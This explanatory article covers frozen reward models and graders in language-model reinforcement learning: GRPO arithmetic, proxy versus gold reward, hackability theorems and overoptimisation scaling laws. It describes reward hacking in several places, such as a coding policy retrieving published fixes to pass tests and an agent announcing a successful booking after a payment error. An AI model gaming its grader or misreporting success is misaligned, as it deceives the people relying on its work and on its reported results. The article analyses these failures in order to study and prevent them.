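# Limits of frozen reward models and evaluators in reinforcement learning

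## How a frozen grader steers training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text and answer questions. The model produces its own answers instead of copying ideal ones written for it, and a separate component, the grader, gives each answer a number. The grader may be a second neural network, a language model with marking instructions, a list of criteria, or a program that runs tests. Researchers call the model under training the policy because it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for every prompt.

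The policy changes with every update, often thousands of times in one training run, but the grader is usually frozen, meaning that engineers build it before training and don't change it afterward. The grader therefore scores the outputs of a model that moves steadily away from the one its builders worked with.

### The training loop

Each training step begins with a prompt from a dataset, such as a request to summarise a news article. The policy generates several outputs, which differ because it picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to learned probabilities. The grader takes the prompt and one output at a time and returns a score, the reward. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the updated policy receives the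 next prompt.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the update to a product of two quantities. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output and $\theta$ for the weights of the policy $\pi_\theta$, it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to move the weights to make this output more probable. The factor $\Psi$ represents how good the output was. The weights move along the gradient if $\Psi$ is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. The grader affects the update only through $\Psi$. In this scheme, even a judge that writes a page of reasoning before its verdict contributes only one number, and two outputs for the same prompt with the same score get the same $\Psi$, however much they differ.

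### Kinds of grader

A **reward model** is a neural network that gives an output a numerical score. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. It learns from pairwise preferences, in which people choose the better of two outputs for the same prompt. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a standard procedure in which both outputs come from an initial model, so the training data consist of what the policy wrote before reinforcement learning began.

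A **judge** is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs. Lambert reproduces an early and influential judge prompt, with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to avoid favouring the longer answer or the one shown first, and to give a verdict of A, B or tie. A judge needs no preference data of its own, and rewording the prompt is enough to make it a different grader.

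A **rubric** is a written list of criteria that the judge uses to grade an output. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a setup in which the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the answers. For example, a rubric for medical advice might give five points for naming the likely cause, three for stating when to see a doctor, and two for plain language. An output that meets only the first and last criteria would earn seven points out of ten.

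An **answer checker** compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. Developers often prompt the policy to put its answer in a marked box so that it is easy to find, and some add a small separate reward for following the format.

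A **test suite** does the same job for software by running the policy's code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds such graders from real repairs to public code. The pipeline splits each repair into the fix and the accompanying tests, then restores the software to its broken state. It keeps the tests as a grader only if they fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This guarantees that the tests can tell those two versions apart, but not that they match the written task.

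One training run can combine several of these. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using fixed rules for mathematics problems with a definite result, a compiler and test cases for programming problems, and a learned reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. The Qwen Team considers unit tests easy to run and fairly hard to game, but says they cover only a small part of what the user wanted. Judges come closer to the user's intent, but an improving policy can exploit them more easily. Human experts capture that intent well and are hard to exploit, but they cannot grade outputs at the volume that training needs.

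### Fitting a reward model to preferences

The standard way of turning human choices into scores goes back to a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Let $r(x, y_c)$ be the reward model's score for the output that the annotator chose and $r(x, y_r)$ its score for the one that the annotator rejected. The model's predicted probability of that choice is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

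and training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If both outputs have the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen output leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13 and the network gets a correspondingly large correction.

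Only the difference between the scores appears in the formula. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction or loss, so a score of 3 means nothing on its own. For this reason, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged zero before comparing the models. The loss also does not directly constrain the scores of outputs unlike those in the pairs, so the network's scores for such outputs are extrapolations.

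### From scores to updates

If training pursued the score without restraint, it could carry the policy far from the fluent text it started with and into territory where the grader's numbers have little behind them. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

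Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a large value keeps the policy near its starting point and a small one lets it move further to increase reward. The reference model is also frozen, but it is not a grader, because it is used to measure how far the policy has moved and not whether an output is good.

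This objective has an exact solution, which shows how much the grader settles in advance. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an output's odds over its rival by $e^2$, or about 7.4, relative to the reference model. If $r$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are both frozen, the optimal policy is fixed before the first update. The grader steers training toward that policy, although real runs stop short of it and practical algorithms rescale the rewards along the way.

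One such algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An update needs to know whether a score is high or low, and high compared with what? Earlier practice trained an additional network to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares each output with the others for the same prompt; the DeepSeek researchers sampled 64 per question. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

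$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and this quantity takes the place of $\Psi$ for every token of the output. GRPO adds the KL penalty described above, and a clipping rule that removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has already moved a set proportion in the desired direction.

Take four summaries of the same article with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so they deviate from it by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations average 0.05, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.224. Division gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes the last two summaries likelier, the fourth three times as strongly as the third, and makes the first two less likely. (This calculation divides the sum of squares by the number of outputs, as *Klear-Reasoner*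 (2025) writes it. Software that divides by one less gives 1.16 and 0.39 in place of 1.34 and 0.45.)

Subtracting the group's mean removes the general level of the scores, so a grader that gives every summary two points too many does no harm. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the spread as well. Scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.503 and 0.504 produce the same four advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a difference that may be only noise in the grader can change the policy as much as a real one. When all the scores are identical, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, which is known as saturation. If an answer checker passes one of four outputs, that output gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation favours prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the outputs succeed, and that some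 researchers have proposed leaving this step out.

This arithmetic cannot detect a mistaken score. If the summary that scored 0.8 contains an invented quotation that the grader missed, it is still reinforced the most of the four. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) concludes more generally that checking the wrong thing sends the policy in a different direction rather than holding it back.

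### What "frozen" covers

Graders have several parts, and engineers can hold some of them still while changing others.

| Grader | Parts that can stay fixed |
|---|---|
| Reward model | Network weights |
| Judge | Weights of the judge; its prompt |
| Rubric with judge | Criteria and their point values; weights and prompt of the judge |
| Answer checker | Reference answers; the rule for deciding equivalence |
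| Test suite | The tests; the software environment in which they run |

Calling a grader "frozen" can mean different things. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the criteria change as the policy changes, but the model that applies them keeps the same weights. The frozen evaluator in *Verify by Doing* (2026) has fixed instructions, rubrics and skills, but it collects new observations about each piece of work it inspects.

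How long the grader stays frozen also matters. *DeepSeekMath* includes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps the reward model fixed for one round, then trains it further on outputs from the current policy, mixed with 10% older data, before the next round starts. *Reward Engine* (2026) uses a similar schedule for a system that revises its answers under a reward, and repairs defects found in the reward during a round only after that round ends. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) is stricter. It studies a learned substitute for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and keeps this evaluator fixed throughout GRPO. A reward is final once the time limit for checking has passed.

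### Why engineers freeze the grader

Cost is much of the reason for freezing a grader. Human preference labels are expensive to collect, as Gao and colleagues note, and a reward model needs new labels on new outputs to keep up with the policy. Once trained, though, a reward model can be used for more than one task, as Wu (2025) observes in *A Comprehensive Survey on Learning from Rewards for Large Language Models*. Revising only the criteria is cheaper than retraining, but *DynamicRubric* still reports extra model calls that lengthen the run. Some teams avoid learned graders for related reasons. *VERIFY-RL* (2026) cites the complexity of training another model and the risk of reward hacking. A program that checks answers avoids most of these costs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such programs because they return the same score every time,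 cost almost nothing to run, and require no second model.

A frozen grader also keeps the target in the formula above fixed. If the grader's weights or criteria change partway through, training may discourage outputs it previously reinforced, and the policy has to unlearn what it just learned.

A fixed grader also lets engineers compare average rewards from different points in training. If the grader changed, they couldn't tell whether a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 came from a better policy or a more lenient grader. The comparison still assumes that the grader is as accurate on late outputs as on early ones, which freezing it does not ensure.

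### Proxy reward and gold reward

A hotel manager cannot sleep in every room, so she judges her cleaners by a photograph of each finished room, taken from the doorway, and pays a bonus for the best pictures. The grader is frozen if the camera stays in the doorway all year. The photograph's score is the proxy reward, which the cleaners have a reason to raise. It stands in for the gold reward, which is what a guest would think after a night in the room. For a while the two improve together, because a made bed looks good and is good to sleep in. Then a cleaner discovers that the photographs don't show the floor under the bed and starts sweeping the dust there. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task that the score was meant to measure.

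A frozen grader can also influence which outputs are used without any training. In best-of-n, a system samples n outputs and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Similarly, instead of paying a bonus, the manager could have eight cleaners prepare eight similar rooms and give her most important guest the one with the best photograph. The cleaners' habits wouldn't change, but her choice would still favor rooms that look better in photographs than they are.

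*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true objective for language models as $r^*(x,y)$, the proxy as $\tilde r(x,y)$, and the gap between them as $r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$. It calls a reward misspecified when the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true objective. This definition suits an update like GRPO's because the update discards the general level of the scores.

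Researchers cannot measure the true objective directly, so they also have to choose a stand-in for the gold reward. Gao and colleagues use a large reward model in place of human annotators. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses the unanimous verdicts of three advanced language models from different developers. Both stand-ins are better described as stronger graders than as the truth, and comparing the proxy with a stand-in will not reveal faults they share.

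The term "reward hacking" has a narrow and a broad sense. Wang and colleagues use it only when training shifts the policy towards outputs that score well while the true objective suffers. This is close to overoptimisation, the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls. The Qwen Team applies the term to any output that passes the tests without genuinely solving the task, such as when a coding model retrieves the original fix from the internet. The final code may be faultless, but the policy has earned its reward for finding a published fix, and the update will make it more likely to look for one next time.

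## Three views on whether graders can stay frozen

When a coding model starts earning rewards for fixes it found online, engineers can block its access to them and resume training. Researchers disagree about how often such repairs will be needed. Some expect every grader to become unreliable as the policy improves, and think its builders will have to keep revising it. Others think a grader can last a whole training run if the work is easy enough to check or the optimisation is mild enough. A third group accepts revision but wants part of the grading to stay fixed, because a grader and a policy that adapt only to each other may end up making the same mistakes.

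### The case for a grader that changes

*The Verification Horizon* gives the most general form of this view. Its first premise is that every grader is a proxy for the user's intent, which users often can't state in full until they see a result that violates it. Its second is that training widens the gap between proxy and intent, because the policy learns to exploit their differences as well as to satisfy the grader. The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable, so developers must keep rebuilding the grader alongside it. They describe a cycle in which a new grader guides the policy well until the policy outpaces it and either hacks the reward or saturates the scores. A better grader then restores guidance for a time.

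Other researchers reach the same conclusion by arguing that a frozen grader limits how good the policy can become. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, assume that agents better than humans will need feedback better than humans can give. They argue that human ability may cap the usual reward model, because it learns from human preferences, and that it can't improve while the policy trains, because it is frozen. They instead have the language model judge its own answers, so that its judging can improve along with its answering. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, call the problem a "competence mismatch", in which a fixed reward model judges a policy that keeps improving.

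Exploitation and ceilings are separate problems. A grader might have no exploitable fault and still be unable to tell a good proof from a better one. One fault might also ruin the training run even if the grader can make very fine distinctions.

The ceiling argument also rests on an unstated premise that better outputs need a better grader. A tennis line judge can call a serve out without being able to return it. A frozen grader holds the policy back only if judging gets harder as the outputs improve, and only once the policy has used up any lead the grader had at the start. Fresh human labels would address only one of the two limits that Yuan and colleagues name, because they would let the reward model keep learning but would still come from humans.

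The exploitation argument has a different weakness. If every grader is only a proxy, so is its replacement. Rebuilding the grader allows another period of useful training, but the premises don't establish how long that period will be or whether it will be longer than the last. The conclusion is also very broad. It covers even a checker that compares a sum with the correct total, where a policy has little to exploit beyond faults in how the checker reads the answer. The Qwen Team cites a mathematical result to support the claim that sustained optimisation makes hacking inevitable, but the result is narrower than the claim.

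### What the theorem on hackable rewards proves

The result comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, who asked when a policy could improve by the proxy reward and get worse by the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under the true reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the same quantity under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

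$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the pair of rewards is hackable. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe if the robot follows a fixed plan, but not if it can act randomly. A robot that flips a coin, cleaning the attic on heads and nothing on tails, earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. One that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, although the second has the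 higher true reward.

The main theorem generalises the coin toss. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a region where one can change every action probability slightly in any direction without leaving the region. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The set of all policies meets the condition, as do the set of policies that score within some small margin of the best and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Excluding bad or erratic policies therefore doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

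The proof is short when a policy can choose one of two plans at random at the start and stick to it. If the rewards are unhackable, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Consider a mixture that plays the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the mixture passes through every possible level of each reward. Any other policy $\pi$ therefore matches the true reward of the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$ and the proxy reward of the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them beats $\pi$ under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts unhackability. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking. The proof is harder for policies that can't commit to a plan in this way, and it uses the fact that total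 reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a geometric picture, in which the rewards disagree about some pair of policies wherever a small change to the policy can raise one reward and lower the other.

According to a second theorem, every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem, which fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two policies. If the true reward ranks one of the two higher, a proxy can only keep that order, reverse it or tie them, which makes it equivalent, hackable or constant, respectively. The correction matters little for larger sets. The theorem's proof gradually changes the true reward towards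 one that reverses the order of some pair of policies, and stops when a pair is tied. The resulting proxy may therefore rank policies as the true reward does, except for tying one pair, so the theorem gives no assurance about a reward model trained on preference data.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The main theorem assumes that training can adjust the probabilities in each context separately, but a model that writes 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can meet more than $50{,}000^{99}$ contexts. A network with a trillion weights cannot adjust them all independently, so the policies it can reach form a set without volume. Skalse and colleagues do not settle whether such sets allow an unhackable proxy, and they give one example that does and one that doesn't. Few engineers would expect their reward model to be unhackable, but that judgement rests on experience,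 not on the theorem.

A hackable reward model doesn't always get hacked. Suppose a prompt has three possible summaries, worth 10, 5 and 0 to the user, and a reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 10, 9 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle summary scores 9 with the reward model and is worth 5 to the user. A policy that writes the best summary 60% of the time and the worst 40% averages 6 on both measures. The reward model is hackable because switching from the second policy to the first raises the score but leaves the user worse off. Even so, training that fully maximizes either reward ends with the best summary.

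Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem makes no assumption about the training path, so it doesn't show whether a run will ever move from the better policy to the worse one. It also ignores the size of the loss, and they suggest counting only reversals where the loss exceeds some threshold. The definition also counts cases where the proxy undervalues excellent behaviour. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could solve climate change but is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes.

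Later researchers have responded to this strictness in different ways. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of hacking should set a threshold for the true reward below which hacking has occurred. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to just two policies, the reference policy and the one that is best under a repaired proxy. Unhackability then means only that the proxy doesn't rank the worse policy above the better one. This requirement is much weaker and perhaps closer to what an engineer wants to know.

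The theorem also doesn't particularly support updating the grader. It doesn't involve time, and a grader that replaces a hackable one is hackable too unless it ranks every policy correctly. Skalse and colleagues conclude instead that developers must limit the set of possible policies, control the optimisation, or look for methods that don't optimise a reward.

### The appeal to Rice's theorem

In a footnote, the Qwen Team cites a second mathematical result, Rice's theorem (1953), as independent support. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

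No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P, discards the result, and then sorts its input. The new program sorts lists correctly exactly when P finishes running, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

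This rules out a perfect grader for all programs, which is one of the claims in *The Verification Horizon*, but it doesn't rule out a good grader for the programs that a policy writes. A grader can run a program on a listed input and fail it if it doesn't give the right output within ten seconds, which a computer can always check. A grader may also reject whatever it can't confirm, or require a formal proof along with the code and check the proof. These graders will reject some correct programs, which loses some training signal but doesn't reward any wrong answers.

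Neither Rice's theorem nor the theorem on hackable rewards is about freezing. Rice's theorem applies equally to a grader that engineers have just rebuilt, and it holds whether or not anyone trains a policy. The Qwen Team's argument rests mainly on the premise that optimisation widens the gap, which neither theorem establishes.

### The case for a frozen grader

The best argument for keeping a grader frozen starts from the fact that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as Jason Wei (2025) points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether it works. Wei also gives examples of tasks that take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, fact-checking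 an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but researchers would need years to test it.

The asymmetry isn't fixed, because people can do some of the checking in advance. With an answer key, a marker who couldn't solve a competition problem can mark it at a glance, and test cases with ample coverage do the same for code. Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

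- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the result tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank several solutions to one problem, and doesn't only pass or fail them.

Wei doesn't discuss freezing, but the argument can be extended to it. An answer key is a frozen grader. It already contains the results of the skill used to prepare it, and a correct answer matches it whether the policy that produced the answer is weak or very strong. If checking an answer doesn't require the ability to solve the problem, a policy can become better than its grader at solving without becoming better at checking. The referee in Lu and colleagues' comparison could then stay the same however good the player became.

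The fourth property is the difficult one, because how closely a check tracks quality depends on which solutions are checked, and a grader's builders can only measure this on solutions they have. A test suite may separate good code from bad almost perfectly when honest programmers wrote all of it, and do much worse on code from a policy that has been optimized to pass over thousands of updates. None of the five properties requires resistance to this kind of optimization, which the Qwen Team calls robustness and treats as a separate requirement. In the Instagram example, too, the quick check covers what a user can see, such as whether photographs load, but misses hidden qualities, such as whether the site encrypts passwords. *The Verification Horizon* claims that for today's coding agents the asymmetry has already reversed.

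A frozen grader may also be good enough if training doesn't push against it very hard. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work out a simple case for best-of-n. Suppose proxy and gold scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With $N$ samples and proxy scores $P_1,\dots,P_N$, the average gold score $G$ of the kept output is

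$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{kept}}] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max(P_1,\dots,P_N)\big].$$

The highest of 16 proxy scores averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A mediocre grader with $\rho = 0.5$ therefore picks outputs that are 0.88 standard deviations better than average, or about 1.25 with 100 samples. This is half of what a perfect grader would gain, but more selection always helps a little. The result assumes that the grader's errors are random noise, no worse among the outputs it scores highest than anywhere else. Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge that gold reward falls under heavy optimisation in real cases and that their formula can't produce such a fall, which requires errors concentrated where the proxy score is high. Limited optimisation is thus a sound policy as long as the errors behave like noise, and engineers can only find out when that stops being true by measuring.

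Some researchers value a frozen grader for its consistency. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, build a rubric from records of AI agents handling customer requests, each labeled with whether the agent succeeded. A language model reads the cases the current rubric got wrong, along with the correct labels, and rewrites the criteria. After several rounds, the researchers freeze the version that agrees best with a separate set of labels. They call the result a "fixed, reproducible instrument" because the same record always gets the same verdict and a reader can trace that verdict to a named criterion. In one case, the frozen rubric failed an agent that had announced a successful booking after the booking system returned a payment error, while a generic rubric passed it.

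Quinn and colleagues argue that a grader needs contact with real outcomes but can have it before training starts. In the revision step, the rubric's author repeatedly sees agents that sounded successful but weren't, so the criteria come to describe evidence of success instead of confident prose. This is an incomplete defence of frozen graders in reinforcement learning, though, because they use their rubric to evaluate agents and train no policy against it. The labelled records contain the failures of existing agents, and a policy in training would be rewarded for finding new ones that the grader misses. Reproducibility would then be a drawback, since a trick that fools a perfectly consistent grader once will fool it every time.

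### The case for a fixed anchor

Frozen graders may be vulnerable, but updating them also carries a risk. Wang and colleagues note that a grader compresses many qualities into one score, so a valid proof and an invented one may both get full marks. When developers revise the grader during training, the policy adapts to the revision. Wang and colleagues argue that the policy and grader often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them, and that the policy learns to game the grader.

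Suppose a policy and its judge come from the same language model and train in a closed loop. Both date a treaty to 1920, but it was signed in 1919. The policy writes 1920, the judge approves, and the update makes 1920 likelier. If developers then retrain the judge on its own verdicts about the new outputs, the mistake becomes more entrenched. Policy and judge end up agreeing completely, and no metric inside the loop reveals the error, so someone has to look up the date. Shortcuts can persist in the same way: if the judge favors confident prose and learns from a policy that writes more and more of it, nothing in the loop corrects the preference.

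If the grader and the policy learn from each other, and only disagreement between them prompts a correction, they won't correct an error they share, because it causes no disagreement. The correction must then come from an outside standard that doesn't change when they do.

Lu and colleagues build such a standard into their own system, despite their objection to fixed referees. One model answers open-ended prompts and scores its own answers. Training on those scores alone would be a closed loop, but the same batches also contain mathematics and coding problems with known solutions, and sets of responses that people or other models have already ranked. The model scores each of these sets, and its reward is Kendall's $\tau$, the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. If it orders two of three pairs correctly, $\tau$ is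 $(2-1)/3$, or about 0.33. The rankings stay fixed while the model's weights change throughout training. Lu and colleagues call this data an "external anchor" and intend it to prevent the model from hacking its own rewards.

Reddy and Karmakar propose repeatedly checking the grader against real outcomes. A model states its reasoning as claims with probabilities attached, and a learned predictor scores them immediately so that training needn't wait. Later, a program run or an experiment settles some of the claims, and the predictor learns only from those outcomes. If its average error on them rises above a threshold, the system gives its scores less weight and settles more claims. In mathematics, the check is a proof kernel, the small program that checks formal proofs. They compare the kernel to the trusted core of a secure computer and say that learned graders can extend its reach, but developers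 have to keep checking the graders against it.

The strength of this objection to updating depends on how closed the loop is. A model that judges itself with no outside data is fully exposed to it. Engineers who read transcripts, notice a new trick and write a test for it bring in outside information, which is closer to what *The Verification Horizon* recommends. The argument also can't establish by logic alone that graders and policies "often" converge on shared blind spots, because that is a claim about frequency.

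The anchor needs the same scrutiny as any other frozen grader. A fixed set of human rankings is a proxy for what people want, and it covers only the outputs that existed when someone ranked them. A policy that satisfies a judge matching those rankings will inherit their errors. Running code or checking a proof is different because the same procedure can be applied afresh to each new output. Even so, Reddy and Karmakar go too far when they write that reality "cannot be gamed, only predicted", because the training loop receives a measurement of reality. In one of their own demonstrations, the executed reward is the share of eight input–output examples that a program matches, and a program can match all eight and still compute the wrong function. They also concede that nobody knows how to turn a claim like "this drug target is promising" into something a kernel could check. For much of what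 people ask of language models, choosing an anchor therefore means judging which imperfect standard to trust.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement turns on questions of fact:

- How far can a policy move from its starting point before a frozen reward model's rising score stops tracking quality?
- Does a policy stop improving when it reaches the level of its grader, or can it go well past it?
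- Which of a grader's biases does training pass on to the policy, and how strongly does it amplify them?
- How often do fixed tests and answer checkers reward wrong work once a policy has trained against them?
- Can a grader reliably check work that it could not have produced?
- Do policies trained with an updated grader turn out better by an independent standard, and does that depend on keeping something outside the loop fixed?

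## What happens to a frozen reward model under continued optimisation

Researchers have to measure quality throughout training to learn how far a policy can move before its reward model's score stops tracking quality. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with their stand-in for human annotators. Their experiments produced two formulas for the rise and fall of gold reward, the score given by that stand-in. Later researchers have tested, extended and tried to explain these formulas.

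### The synthetic experiment

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. A language model from the GPT-3 series, fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of prompts, and the answer the gold model scored higher was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then froze each proxy, optimised against it, and scored the results with the gold model.

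They optimised with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplified by dropping the additional network. For both, they measured distance from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. Best-of-n changes no weights, but keeping only the top output still makes some outputs more likely, and the resulting divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 1{,}000$, this is about 5.9 nats, the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.

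### Two curves and their peaks

Gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward climbs and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends back down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, twice as far out. With invented constants $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, gold reward peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, and at $d = 5$ the selected outputs are no better than the untrained policy's average. The peak corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 outputs. Reaching $d = 5$ would require choosing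 the best of roughly 200 billion, so with these constants best-of-n would not lose all its gains in practice.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

Gold reward returns to zero at $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.7$ and the return to zero is at $d = 7.4$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 moves the peak to $d = 20$. The safe distance is very sensitive to $\beta$ because $\beta$ is in the exponent, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training.

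Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the first using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted gold reward well when they ran best-of-n up to 60,000. The second formula can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$ before and after gold reward peaked. An engineer who watches only the proxy score therefore can't tell when quality begins to fall.

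### What moves the peak

Larger reward models did better. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. More preference data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement.

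Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy. The larger policy wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts against the view that a more capable policy exploits its grader's errors sooner. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models able to manipulate a grader deliberately.

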